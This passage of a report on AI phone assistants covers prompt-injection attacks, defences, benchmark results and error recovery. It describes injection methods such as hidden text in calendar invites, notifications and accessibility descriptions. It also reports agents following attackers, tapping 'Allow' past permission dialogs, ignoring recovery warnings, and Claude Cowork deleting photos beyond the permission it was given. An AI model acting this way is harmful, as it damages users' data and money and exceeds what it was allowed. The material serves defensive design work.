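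OpenAI plans to look for the cause and to use further training that rewards the right behaviour. Its decision to give up the launch reflects well on its testing, because it found the problem before release. The problem also means that good behaviour in one version of a model does not guarantee good behaviour in the next.

### Trained judgement or fixed rules

Anthropic relies mainly on the model's judgement. *Claude's new constitution* acknowledges that rules can make a model "more predictable, transparent, and testable", and keeps a few absolute ones for especially serious dangers. But it warns that a model can apply rules badly in situations nobody anticipated, or follow them too rigidly. OpenAI has moved somewhat towards relying on judgement. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need to understand people's intentions so that they can use good judgement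 where their instructions don't cover a situation. thezvi still sees a clear contrast between the Model Spec's rules of action and the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue.

The best argument for letting the model use judgement is that people leave so much out of their instructions. Clubic describes a user who has told ChatGPT to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse. If she later asks for a chocolate cake, ChatGPT should ask whether she wants to make an exception, and order the cake if she does. If she asks for cupcakes for her child's class, it should order them without asking. A rule that blocks every dessert would block the cupcakes too, unless she had thought to make an exception for school parties when she wrote it.

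A model can also rely too much on its own judgement. The Model Spec warns that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines that person's control. If a user asks the model to cancel her gym membership, it may mention that the fee for rejoining is high, but it shouldn't leave the membership active just because it predicts she will regret cancelling.

Fixed rules are easiest to justify when a mistake would be serious and the model's estimates of its own certainty are unreliable. A user can understand "never pay a new account without asking" in advance, and a tester can check whether the model follows it. An instruction to use good sense has neither advantage. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* suggests similar rules for users to set themselves. One forbids the dot from starting a free trial or subscription without explicit approval, and adds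 that a budget is "not authorization to buy something". Under another, approval of one message doesn't extend to later ones.

However, a model can ignore a written rule, as the inbox-deleting agent in Yan's account did. *SpecEval* (2025) found that "significant gaps remain" between developers' published specifications and what their models do. OpenAI said in October that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's tests for measuring this gap. Such tests are easier to write for clear cases than for difficult ones, and thezvi complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have answers too obvious to teach a model much about hard decisions.

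A phone assistant can combine the two approaches. Fixed rules, ideally enforced by software, suit payments, permanent deletion and messages to new recipients, while judgement is better for choosing folder names, wording drafts and deciding to combine two questions into one. The subscription case is harder to assign. Requiring approval for every cancellation would add a pointless question about the language course, but allowing all cancellations would let the assistant delete the old website. A rule against losing data fits both cases, but it only helps if the model first finds out that cancelling the website deletes it.

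## Instructions hidden in what the assistant reads

An assistant that understands its user's requests well can still carry out someone else's. For almost any errand, it has to read text other people wrote, such as emails, calendar invitations, web pages and product descriptions. In a prompt injection, one of those people includes instructions for the assistant in the text. The user may never notice them, because an attacker can put text where software reads it but people don't see it.

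### Why a model may obey a stranger

A language model receives one long sequence of tokens containing the company's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever the assistant has fetched. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that models are useful because they follow instructions in ordinary language, but they can't reliably judge an instruction's importance by where it came from. If an email contains the sentence "forward this to the accountant", the model reads it as if the user had typed it. Software can put labels around the email, but the labels are text too. Developers can also train models to give outside text less weight, which makes them less likely to follow instructions in it but doesn't guarantee that they won't.

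Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data, such as a name. Programmers can largely prevent SQL injection by sending their own commands to the database separately from the data, but a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel.

Telling the model to ignore every instruction in outside text wouldn't work either. Suppose a colleague, Priya, emails to ask for Tuesday's slides, and the user tells the assistant to "deal with Priya's email". The user wants the assistant to do what Priya asked. But if Priya also asked for the user's salary statement, the model has to treat that as outside the user's instruction.

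In a chatbot, a hidden instruction usually produces a bad answer, such as a summary that leaves out an important clause. Some chatbots have leaked data through web addresses, but most harm requires a person to act on the answer. An assistant that acts on a phone can do the harm itself. Google warns that a malicious instruction could lead Gemini's screen automation to place an order without confirmation, change a delivery address or send messages through an app's chat.

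### Data poisoning and action poisoning

Apple divides the results of an injection into two kinds. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the details of an action the user requested. For example, the user asks the assistant to message their mother, and the message goes to the attacker. In action poisoning, the attacker changes which action the assistant takes. For example, the user asks for a summary of an email, and the assistant opens a web page the attacker chose, with the email's text added to the page's address.

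Apple's calendar example is also action poisoning. A user asks a tea app to organise a party, and the app gives the model the user's calendar so it can find a free afternoon. One event contains instructions to delete the user's data. The attacker doesn't need access to the phone, because anyone can send a calendar invitation.

Software can catch action poisoning more easily than data poisoning because the action doesn't fit the task. An assistant planning a party, for example, has no reason to delete anything. In data poisoning, the assistant performs the operation the user asked for, but with false data. It might pay the plumber the right amount but use an account number from a forged email. A confirmation prompt that shows the number helps only if the user knows the correct one.

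Apple advises developers to list the sources that feed their model, mark those that outsiders can influence, and work out how each action could harm the user. In the tea app, the calendar and the friends' feed count as untrusted. Ordering tea could lose the user money, posting to the feed could reveal private information, and deleting a photo could destroy it permanently. Apple doesn't mark the user's saved recipes as untrusted. That may be too trusting, because a recipe could have come from a friend, just as a file on the phone could have arrived as an email attachment.

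### The lethal trifecta on a phone

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three things that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The attacker puts instructions in the untrusted content, and the assistant follows them by finding the private data and sending it to the attacker. An assistant that lacks any one of the three can't complete the theft.

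A phone assistant usually has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* (Sullivan, 2026) notes that Siri AI needs deep access to personal data that Apple had walled off for years. Anyone who knows the user's phone number or email address can send untrusted content, and the assistant can pass data out by sending messages or opening web pages. An email account alone provides all three, because it holds private messages, accepts mail from strangers and can send replies.

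Apple broadens the third element to any action with a side effect. This matters because an assistant that can't send data can't leak it to an attacker, but the attacker may still be able to use the assistant to do damage, such as deleting the user's photos.

Users can also assemble the trifecta themselves by combining connectors that could each be harmless alone. One might give an assistant access to private documents, another might let it read public web pages, and a third might let it post messages. Willison argues that MCP encourages people to mix tools this way, and that the companies behind the separate tools can't protect users from the combination. When researchers found such leaks in finished products, the makers usually fixed them by closing the route through which data could leave.

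### MobileWorldSafety

Earlier benchmarks covered prompt injection on phones only partly. Only 50 of the 250 tasks in MobileSafetyBench, which researchers used to test Aura and SeerGuard, contain injected instructions. The benchmark deals mainly with risky user requests and unwanted side effects. GhostEI-Bench concentrates on notifications, pop-ups and windows that cover part of the screen. *MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) instead puts malicious instructions into the ordinary content that an agent has to read to do its job.

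The researchers adapted 142 harmless tasks from an existing test and ran them on simulated Android phones with 13 real apps: Mail, Messages, Calendar, Contacts, Clock, Files, Gallery, Camera, Chrome, Maps, the work chat Mattermost, the social network Mastodon and a shopping app called Taodian. Mail is used in 57 tasks and Messages in 33. Just under half of the tasks use only one app, and 22 also involve tools from MCP servers. The user's request is always innocent, and the attacker controls only content that an outsider could plausibly supply.

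Malicious instructions reach the agent through messages addressed to the user, web pages, posts in shared spaces, stored records such as PDFs and calendar events, or results from outside tools. They can make the agent leak documents, make wrong payments, delete data, make false statements or send phishing links to other people.

After each run, software checks the phone's final state, for instance whether an email went to the attacker's address. If that doesn't settle the matter, a language model reads the log and judges what happened. On 76 such cases from two of the agents, it agreed with a human expert 70 times. Chen and colleagues then calculate two rates, leaving out runs in which the agent never reached the malicious instruction:

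```
attack success  = runs in which the agent began or completed the harm
                  / runs in which it reached the instruction

task completion = runs in which it resisted and finished the user's task
                  / runs in which it reached the instruction
```

They tested four general-purpose models and two models specialised in operating screens.

| Agent | Runs that never reached the instruction | Attack success | Task completion |
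|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 66.9% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 18 | 51.6% | 46.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24 | 49.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 47.5% | 44.2% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5 (specialised) | 36 | 44.3% | 50.9% |
| MAI-UI-8B (specialised) | 53 | 40.4% | 47.2% |

All four general-purpose agents acted on the attacker's instruction more often than they safely finished the user's task. An attack counts as successful if the agent takes even one step towards the harm. If only completed attacks counted, the success rate would be 58.5% for Gemini 3 Pro and 33.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, still far too high for a phone.

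The ranking is less reliable. Chen and colleagues ran each task only once per agent because of the cost. With about 120 usable runs per agent, chance could move a rate by some nine percentage points in either direction, so the order of Qwen, Kimi and Claude means little. Chance is less likely to explain Gemini's higher rate. The specialised agents may look safer than they are, because they often got lost before reaching the instruction, and the tasks where they reached it may have been the simpler ones.

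Without any malicious content, Qwen3.5 completed 89 of the same 142 tasks, compared with 58 under attack. Chen and colleagues report that most of the times it followed the attacker were on tasks it would have failed anyway. They suggest that an agent struggling with a complicated task follows a clear injected instruction as a "shortcut". The models that tapped "Allow" to get past a permission dialog may have had a similar weakness. But this doesn't explain why Gemini 3 Pro, which reached the malicious text most often, was also the most vulnerable.

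Instructions hidden in emails and text messages worked well against all the general-purpose agents, while those in tool results worked least often. Attacks reduced the number of screen-only tasks Qwen completed from 59 to 35, but the number it completed with MCP tools fell only from 15 to 14. This gives some support to preferring app functions over screen control, although the MCP result is based on only 22 tasks, and a structured result can still contain free text, such as a restaurant review, that could hide instructions.

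The rates measure how easily an attacker can mislead these models, not how often phone owners come to harm. Commercial assistants often have to get the user's approval before a consequential step, but none of the tested agents did. In the main test, they also had no instructions about untrusted content. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from autumn 2025, so newer models may do better. Chen and colleagues left notifications and pop-ups out of the study.

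### Hidden text and the software around the model

In *Not an A11y*, Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026) tested notifications, windows that appear over an app, and text that people can't see on the screen but that Android includes in the screen description it provides for screen readers. Many phone agents rely on this description because it takes less computing to process and is more dependable than a screenshot alone.

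In most of the 420 trials, the attacker tried to make the agent leave its task, look up the phone's build number in the settings and include it in its response. The build number was a harmless stand-in for private data. An agent that does this has followed a stranger's instruction and opened an app it had no reason to open, although telling its own user the build number doesn't leak anything.

With the model Gemma 4, attacks succeeded in 82.2% of trials in an agent framework called MobileRun and 75.0% in another called Mobile-Use. With Qwen 3.6, the rates were 54.4% and 15.0%. The software around a model may therefore make a large difference, but the comparison is uneven because MobileRun ran in four configurations, two of them without screenshots, and faced an additional attack through its planning guides. When Chen and colleagues put Qwen3.5 into a more elaborate framework with planning,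 memory and self-checking, the attack success rate hardly changed (52.3% compared with 51.6%).

### Demonstrations and real attacks

Researchers have also misled commercial phone assistants. At the Black Hat USA conference in 2025, a team from the security company SafeBreach presented attacks on Gemini that used calendar invitations, according to Expert Insights' *Any Messaging App Can Deliver a Gemini Hijack* (2026). Google strengthened Gemini's defences, and SafeBreach's Or Yair then used notifications to get around them.

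TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reports that crafted alerts from several messaging apps could change what Gemini told the user, impersonate trusted contacts, trigger connected tools and plant false information in Gemini's long-term memory. The false memories are especially worrying because they can outlast the notification. The Hacker News (2026) adds that the attacker didn't need a malicious app on the phone. Expert Insights reports that the attack also caused Gemini's safeguards to authorise actions the user had never knowingly approved. Requiring confirmation offers little protection if an attacker can make the assistant act as though the user has already given it.

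SafeBreach told Google about the problem privately before publishing its research in June 2026, according to Expert Insights. Google has fixed it by improving content filters on its servers, TechRepublic reports. The Hacker News and TechRepublic report no evidence that anyone used the technique in a real attack.

Researchers from RSAC manipulated the on-device model behind Apple Intelligence on the iPhone in 76 of 100 tests. Fox News' *Is Apple Intelligence on your iPhone really secure?* reports that they informed Apple in October 2025 and that Apple strengthened its protections in iOS 26.4. The tests measured control over the model's responses, not completed actions on someone's phone, and they predate Siri AI. Apfelpage's *Sicherheitslücke Apple Intelligence?* gives the researchers' estimate that 100,000 to a million people might already have been exposed through their apps, but reports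 no sign of an actual attack.

Criminals have started to try the same approach. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August 2026 that they were developing injection tools aimed at AI agents. In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) described emails, found by the security company Barracuda, that target both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. These are real attempts rather than laboratory work, but neither report establishes that a phone assistant carried out the instructions.

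Attacks on phone assistants have worked in demonstrations, and attackers have made real attempts against AI assistants in general, but none of these reports identifies a phone owner who lost money or data. This is only mildly reassuring, because Gemini's screen automation and Siri AI are both less than a year old, so criminals have had little time and few targets. Victims may also mistake an attack for an ordinary error. Someone whose parcel goes to the wrong address will probably blame the assistant before suspecting a hidden sentence in a product description.

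### Deterministic and probabilistic defences

Apple calls preventing these attacks "an active research area" and advises developers to reduce the risk instead of expecting to remove it. It distinguishes deterministic defences, in which ordinary software applies a fixed rule every time, from probabilistic ones, which only make an attack less likely to work. Apple recommends starting with deterministic defences because developers can more easily audit them and reason about what they guarantee. Probabilistic defences can then be a useful addition.

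This preference exists because an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a filter catches 95% of malicious messages. If an attacker sends 20 different ones and each has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one gets through is about 64%. An attacker who tests messages on their own phone first could do better. Willison calls 95% "very much a failing grade" in web security. A rule that blocks all payments works no matter how many messages the attacker sends.

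**Marking untrusted text.** Software can put tags around outside content to mark it as text the model should not treat as instructions, a technique called spotlighting. In Apple's example, a tea app tags posts from the public feed each time it passes them to the model. Spotlighting is a probabilistic defence because the model may still obey the tagged text, and an attacker can write text intended to cancel the tags' effect.

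Chen and colleagues tested a related defence, a standing instruction to treat content from the phone's apps as untrusted. They also tested a three-layer version that added a scanner for suspicious text and a check before each action. The figures are for Qwen3.5.

| Defence | Attack success | Task completion | Runs that resisted but didn't finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 46.8% | 2 |
| Instruction | 37.0% | 47.2% | 20 |
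| Three layers | 35.7% | 45.2% | 24 |

The instruction helped, but in many runs the agent avoided the attack by abandoning the user's task. The additional layers added little protection. The scanner was good at spotting explicit commands to disregard the model's instructions, but many attacks looked like ordinary content for the app. To catch those, a defence has to check where the text came from and whether it conflicts with the user's request.

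**Removing sensitive data.** An assistant can't leak data that its model never receives. If software replaces card numbers with a placeholder before the model reads a receipt, instructions hidden in the receipt can't extract them. This protects only data that the software recognises. It can find card numbers by their predictable format, but it may miss a sentence about a sister's illness. Redaction also doesn't stop an attacker from deleting files.

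Even when a task needs the sensitive data, the model itself often doesn't. In the dentist reminder, the model wrote only "home", and the reminder software looked up the address. The reminder would have worked just as well if the software had also left the street name out of its result.

**Restricting actions.** The strongest restriction is to leave out a tool. If an assistant can't send messages or open web addresses while it summarises an email, the email can't cause it to send anything. Software can also require the user to unlock the phone or approve the action first, although approval is a weak last safeguard when people accept so many harmful requests. These restrictions are deterministic, but they guarantee only that the rule will apply, not that it is sensible. For example, if the software may send messages to any contact, a recipient planted by an attacker will pass the check if they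 are in the contacts.

Such restrictions are harder to apply when an assistant controls the screen. Gemini's virtual window, for example, can't protect a delivery address in a food app from a malicious restaurant listing in the same app.

**Separating planning from reading.** The most ambitious defence keeps outside text away from the model that decides what to do. CaMeL, which Willison described in 2025 as a promising direction, works roughly like this. Suppose a user says, "Text my sister the restaurant address from Leo's email."

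1. A planning model reads only the user's request. It writes a fixed plan: find Leo's email, extract an address, and send it to the sister.
2. Ordinary software finds the email.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address.
4. The software records that this value came from an email, and checks whether its rules allow it to go to the sister.
5. If they do, the software sends the message.

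The planning model never reads the email and the reading model can't call any tools, so an instruction in the email can't add a step or change the recipient. This protects well against action poisoning, but a dishonest sender can still put a false address in the email, which would send the sister to the wrong restaurant.

The design suits requests whose steps the planner can work out in advance. It fits less well when the next step depends on what the assistant reads, as when Gemini uses a course syllabus to fill a shopping cart. The plan could include "search for each title on the list", but choosing an edition means comparing sellers' descriptions. With screen control, almost every step depends on what the screen currently shows. A developer can still fix the shop, the spending limit and the delivery address before the assistant reads anything. A seller's hidden instructions can then influence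 which book goes into the cart, but not where it is delivered.

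## Mistakes without an attacker: finding, undoing and paying for them

An assistant can put the wrong book in the cart even when the seller is honest, for example by misreading an edition number or tapping the listing next to the right one. Blocking hostile text doesn't prevent such mistakes, so users depend on protections that reveal errors early and make them easy to correct.

### Kinds of mistake

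Google's list of possible Gemini mistakes includes tapping the wrong thing, getting a quantity wrong, making an unapproved purchase, forgetting an item, and asking the user to take over a step that Gemini can normally do itself. An assistant that retries or schedules tasks can also place duplicate orders or fail to show reminders, though Google's list doesn't include these mistakes.

| Mistake | Example | How the user finds out |
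|---|---|---|
| **Misunderstood request** | "Order my usual" repeats last week's party order | From the confirmation, if they read it |
| **Wrong tap** | The assistant picks the large car listed beside the standard one | From the price, or when the car arrives |
| **Wrong quantity** | A dozen eggs becomes a dozen boxes | From the total |
| **Half-finished task** | A meeting moves in the user's calendar, but the guests get no notice | When a guest turns up at the old time |
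| **Duplicate action** | The connection drops and the assistant orders again | From two deliveries or two charges |
| **Silent omission** | A reminder never appears | Often when it is too late |

Omissions are the hardest mistakes to notice. If the user has moved since saving their address, the phone can store the dentist reminder without any error but tie it to the old house, so it won't go off when they get home. The assistant's reply was true, and the user has no reason to check because they were relying on the assistant to remind them.

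A spoken refusal does less harm than a silent failure. In *Siri Successes and Failures*, the blogger podfeet (2026) describes asking Siri AI during long walks for reminders triggered by arriving home. Siri AI usually creates them, but sometimes replies that the iPhone has to be unlocked first. This is irritating, but the user knows there is no reminder. BGR's *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI* describes requests that Siri AI did not respond to, which leaves the user unsure whether anything happened.

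A half-finished task can also cause a later mistake. Google notes that items may stay in the cart if the user doesn't complete an order. Someone who abandons an order for milk on Monday and orders milk again on Thursday may therefore pay for both.

### How small errors add up

The earlier estimate that twelve screen steps, each with a 98% chance of success, would all succeed about 78% of the time comes from a simple formula:

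```
p^n

p = the chance that one step succeeds
n = the number of steps
```

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |

An assistant that gets 95% of its steps right sounds dependable, but it would fail at nearly two thirds of 20-step errands.

The formula assumes that errors at different steps are independent, but real errors tend to cluster. Suppose an assistant gets 5% of its steps wrong overall, but all of these errors occur in one task out of ten, where it misunderstands the app and gets half the steps wrong. The other nine tasks succeed, so about 90% of 20-step tasks succeed, instead of the 36% given by the formula. However, a person whose usual supermarket has the confusing app will see nearly all of their orders fail.

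The formula also leaves out recovery. If the assistant notices and repairs a share *r* of its errors, the chance of success becomes:

```
(1 - e × (1 - r))^n

e = the chance of an error at one step
r = the share of errors that the assistant repairs
```

If an assistant makes an error on 5% of steps and repairs four out of five of those errors, 1% of steps leave an unrepaired error, and a 20-step task succeeds 82% of the time. The actual success rate would be somewhat lower, because repairs take extra steps that can also fail.

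In *AndroidFlux*, Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) measured how often phone agents recover from mistakes. They took 80 tasks in which an agent had made a recoverable mistake, restored the simulated phone to the moment after the first error, and let various agents continue. Gemini Flash 3.0 finished 27.5% of the tasks from that point, compared with 40% from a clean start. When the same model ran in MobileRun, software that makes a model reassess and replan as it works, it finished 67.5% after the error and 78.75% from a clean start.

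A first error therefore makes success less likely but not impossible. Some of MobileRun's advantage may come from settings, since Gemini Flash 3.0 alone recovered in 41.25% of cases when its explicit reasoning was switched off. The study also left out errors that nobody could repair, such as sending a message to the wrong person.

### How reliable assistants are now

AndroidWorld is the usual test of phone agents. It has 116 tasks on a simulated Android phone, and software checks the phone's state at the end. Lim and colleagues compared published scores with their own runs in one common setup.

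| Agent | Published score | Score in the common setup |
|---|---|---|
| MobileRun with Gemini Flash 3.0 | None | 81.9% |
| FinalRun | 97.4% | 71.6% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 69.0% | 66.4% |
| Mobile-Agent-v3-32B | 73.3% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 81.9% | 54.3% |

The lower scores don't prove that the published ones were wrong. Lim and colleagues ran FinalRun with Gemini Flash 3.0, and FinalRun's developers may have used a stronger model. But scores evidently depend on the whole setup, not just the model. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 56.0% in a comparison in *HyMobileAgent* (2026) and 71.8% in *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), where it worked through typed commands.

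The best agents now complete about four in five of these tasks, and *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes the test as close to saturated for specialised agents on simple tasks in a single app. Agents score lower on harder tests. The agent in *HyMobileAgent* scored 82.6% on AndroidWorld but 42.0% on a separate set of tasks on physical phones with Chinese apps.

Progress on harder tests is fast, though. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) reports a success rate of 82.1% on the screen-control part of MobileWorld, a test with longer tasks that cross several apps. Doubling the number of steps allowed raised the rate to 85.5%.

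AndroidWorld tests whether an agent can complete short everyday tasks in familiar apps from a clean starting state. Its score is a poor measure of harm, because a failed task counts the same whether the agent gave up or changed the wrong contact. An assistant that scores 80% and stops when confused could be safer than one that scores 90% but keeps going.

**OSWorld 2.0** tests much longer work on desktop computers. Its 108 tasks would take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the rules, matching receipts to bank charges, and responding to an email that arrives midway. Software checks each result against 27 points on average. *RSIAgent* (2026), which uses the same test, sets out the two ways to total the scores:

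```
partial score   = the average of the task scores, each from 0 to 1
full completion = the share of tasks with a score of exactly 1
```

The best agent in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks, though its score with partial credit was 54.8%. These figures imply that it earned about 43% of the credit on the tasks it didn't complete. Partial credit is useful to researchers, but an expense claim with the right receipts and the wrong amount would still be rejected.

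Agents were less likely to fully complete longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. Agents also did poorly on many tasks that people find easy, such as closing a pop-up that keeps moving. These results date from June 2026, and newer models may do better. Few phone errands resemble a two-hour expense claim, so the results are more relevant to long paperwork than to ordering lunch.

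**Siri AI** has no comparable public score. The technology writer David Pogue tried 125 requests on the finished version in September 2026. Six Colors' *David Pogue tests Siri AI* (2026) mentions "some surprising successes and a few failures", and finds that the failures show Siri needs to connect to more apps, including Health. Pogue chose the requests himself, so even an exact count of failures would not give the failure rate for ordinary users. What people ask also depends on what they expect to work. Christoffel (2026), in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, writes that he had learned to rely on the old Siri for only a few things, such as reminders, timers and music.

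*A Day in the Life of Siri AI* (Pogue, 2026) logs a busy day of travel, and nearly all the requests in it are for information. Siri found a hotel membership number and a flight time, and sent a photo to Pogue's wife at his request. It failed to find a picture of him with Apple's Tim Cook. When he asked for the closest food, Siri directed him to a vending machine inside a locked government building. The machine may well have been the closest food, so an automatic check could have accepted that answer.

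The log is good evidence that Siri AI is useful for finding things, but it contains too few actions to show how safely Siri AI changes them. An assistant that can't place orders avoids the risk of ordering the wrong item. Tom's Guide's *Apple’s Siri AI still lags behind Gemini and Alexa+ on Apple HomeView* found that, when asked for a pizza, Siri on Apple's new home display offered to make a call, while Amazon's assistant ordered one.

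### Checking the result, undoing it and trying again

A model may wrongly report that a task is finished, so software should check what changed without relying on that report. Suppose the user asks for two cartons of milk. The assistant's software records the item and quantity before shopping begins, then compares them with the contents of the cart afterwards. If the model tapped the plus button once too often, the software finds three cartons and corrects the number.

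This check catches wrong taps and wrongly entered quantities, but not a misunderstood request. If speech recognition turns "two" into "ten", a cart with ten cartons passes, so the confirmation has to show the user the quantity.

Reminders need a check too. Software can confirm that the entry exists, that the reminder app still has access to the phone's location, and that the user has visited the saved address recently. It could also add a fallback, so that the dentist reminder appears at 8 pm if the phone hasn't registered an arrival by then.

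Agents do little to find or undo their mistakes by themselves. The agents in *OSWorld 2.0* spent less than 7% of their effort on recovery and repair, and often submitted work without checking the details that mattered. In the expense task, a submitted claim could still contain wrong fields or lack documents.

**Restore points.** Before changing anything, software can save the original details, such as the time of a meeting or the names and locations of files. A small record for each task is better than a full backup of the phone, because restoring last night's backup to recover one calendar event could erase everything the user has done today. The record must be stored where the model can't change it, or the model could overwrite it by mistake.

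If the assistant moves deleted items to a bin, the user can restore them for a few weeks. A short delay before a message is sent lets the user cancel it, but only if they are looking at the phone. For an unattended task at night, the assistant could hold messages until morning, unless a delay would defeat their purpose.

**Harmless retries.** Suppose an assistant orders a pizza and the connection drops before the shop replies. The order may never have arrived, or the shop may have accepted it and only the reply got lost. If the assistant gives up, there may be no dinner, and if it tries again, there may be two. Programmers solve this by attaching a unique key to the request:

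```
place_order
  item: one large margherita
  key:  7f3a
```

If the shop receives the same key again, it returns the result of the first order instead of making another pizza. The assistant's software has to create the key and reuse it for every retry. If the model retries by writing a new tool call and the software gives that call a new key, the shop will treat it as a new order. A new key is correct when the user wants a second pizza.

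Some operations are safe to repeat. Setting the quantity to two gives the same result however often it runs, but each tap on "add one" adds another item. An assistant that controls the screen usually can't attach a key to a tap so that the shop recognizes a repeat, so it should check the app's list of recent orders before trying again. If the order isn't there, the list may not have updated yet, and the assistant should wait or ask the user.

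**Handing back a stuck task.** An assistant that can't continue should stop and describe where things stand. After a failed checkout, it might tell the user: "The cart has two cartons of milk and a dozen eggs. I pressed 'Pay' once, and the app showed an error. Your order history doesn't list an order yet. Please check your bank app before paying again." The user then knows what has changed and that the payment may have gone through. If the assistant said only "Something went wrong", the user could easily press "Pay" again without checking.

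When an agent goes wrong late in a task, handing the task over where it stopped may work better than starting again. Lim and colleagues tested two remedies on 312 restored errors. The first returned the agent to the moment just before its mistake. This raised success by 8.76 percentage points when the agent had taken at most three steps before the mistake, and by 3.41 points when it had taken seven or more. The second gave the agent one next step, taken either from an attempt that later succeeded or from one that failed. The step from a successful attempt made no useful difference early in a task, but added 5.86 points late in one. The phones were simulated and the better step came from another agent, but a person who corrects one step could plausibly help in the same way.

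Some agents force their way past an obstacle instead of stopping. When one agent in *OSWorld 2.0* met an unexpected prompt, it repeatedly shut down the office program and ignored warnings about recovering documents. Across 216 runs by two models, agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks. Bypassing the interface isn't always harmful, but it can skip warnings that an app's developer added to prevent a loss.

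### A deleted photo folder

In February 2026, venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork to tidy his wife's desktop. Claude Cowork is an agent from Anthropic that works on files in folders the user selects. It runs on a computer rather than a phone, but phone assistants are starting to take on this task. According to dev.ua, the agent asked for permission to delete temporary Microsoft Office files, and Davidov agreed. It then deleted a folder of family photos.

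NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that the agent deleted more than 15,000 photos spanning 15 years. It used a typed system command that bypassed the Trash, and the usual recovery tools failed. Apple's support staff then helped the user restore the files through iCloud Drive.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists the case, but its record and the press reports rest on Davidov's own account. They differ somewhat on the cause. NDTV reports that the agent targeted the wrong folder while cleaning up temporary files, while dev.ua quotes Davidov as saying that it tried to rename the folder and deleted it by accident. If he is right, the confirmation he gave was for an operation unrelated to the photos, and the damage came from a rename that looked too harmless to need approval.

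In *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC*, Landymore partly blames the husband. But a person who reads "temporary Office files" and agrees has made a sensible decision based on the information shown. Better software would have made the mistake easy to reverse.

Suppose a user asks a phone assistant to clear out old screenshots. A careful design could work like this:

1. The model proposes a list of files. Software counts 412 files and checks that all of them are in the screenshots folder. If one is elsewhere, it stops.
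2. Software saves each file's name, location and date in a record that the model can't change.
3. The phone asks the user: "Move 412 screenshots to the bin? You can restore them until 4 January."
4. Software moves the files. The model has no tool for permanent deletion, and renaming a folder can't remove what is in it.
5. Software counts again. If it finds only 409 files in the bin, it looks for the other three before reporting success.
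6. A week later, the user misses a picture of a parking permit and restores that file to its old place.
7. After 30 days, the phone empties the bin.

This design would probably have saved Davidov's photos at the first step or the fourth. The deleted files take up space until the phone empties the bin, but a user who needs room immediately can look through the bin and empty it themselves.

Folders synchronised between a phone and a laptop need extra care, because deleting a file on one device usually deletes it on the other, so a synchronised copy isn't a backup. Davidov was lucky that iCloud Drive keeps deleted files for a time, as the loss could have been permanent if it had been discovered months later.

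### Payments and messages need compensation

A user can recover deleted files from a bin because the phone still controls them. Once money or a message has gone to somebody else, the user needs that person's cooperation to undo the mistake. Even if a shop refunds the full price, the money may take days to return, and the user may have missed a bill in the meantime. A colleague who has read a private remark sent by mistake will still know what it said, even after an apology.

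Database designers faced this problem long before designers of assistants did. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described sagas, long jobs split into smaller steps that each take effect immediately. Each step has a compensating action that makes up for it if a later step fails. This action may not undo the step completely, as when an airline cancels a ticket but keeps a fee.

| Action | Possible compensation | What remains |
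|---|---|---|
| Order goods | Cancel or return them | Postage, and days without the money |
| Book a ride | Cancel it | A cancellation fee, and a driver's wasted trip |
| Send a wrong time | Send a correction | Confusion if the person reads only the first message |
| Reveal a secret | Ask the recipient to delete it | The recipient still knows |

The assistant can limit the harm from a failed step by leaving the steps that are hardest to undo until last. Suppose it has to book a flight and a hotel and tell a friend when the user will arrive. It should first reserve a hotel room with free cancellation, then buy the non-refundable flight, and message the friend once both bookings exist. If no flight is available, it can cancel the room and the user loses nothing. If it worked in the opposite order and then found the hotel full, the user could be left with a useless $300 ticket and a friend waiting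 at the airport.

An action meant to correct a mistake can also make things worse. If an assistant has texted the wrong Anna, a long explanation may reveal more than the first message. Cancelling a wrong order may lose the user a discount that the shop no longer offers. The assistant should therefore propose a remedy, explain its downsides, and let the user choose, unless waiting would make the loss larger.

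### Who bears the loss

Google tells users of screen automation that they are responsible for what Gemini does, "including mistakes and unexpected results like purchases". It also advises against using the feature for emergencies or tasks involving sensitive information. Google's statement about responsibility concerns only Google and the user. Other rules, which differ between countries, determine whether the user owes the shop money and whether a bank has to refund the payment.

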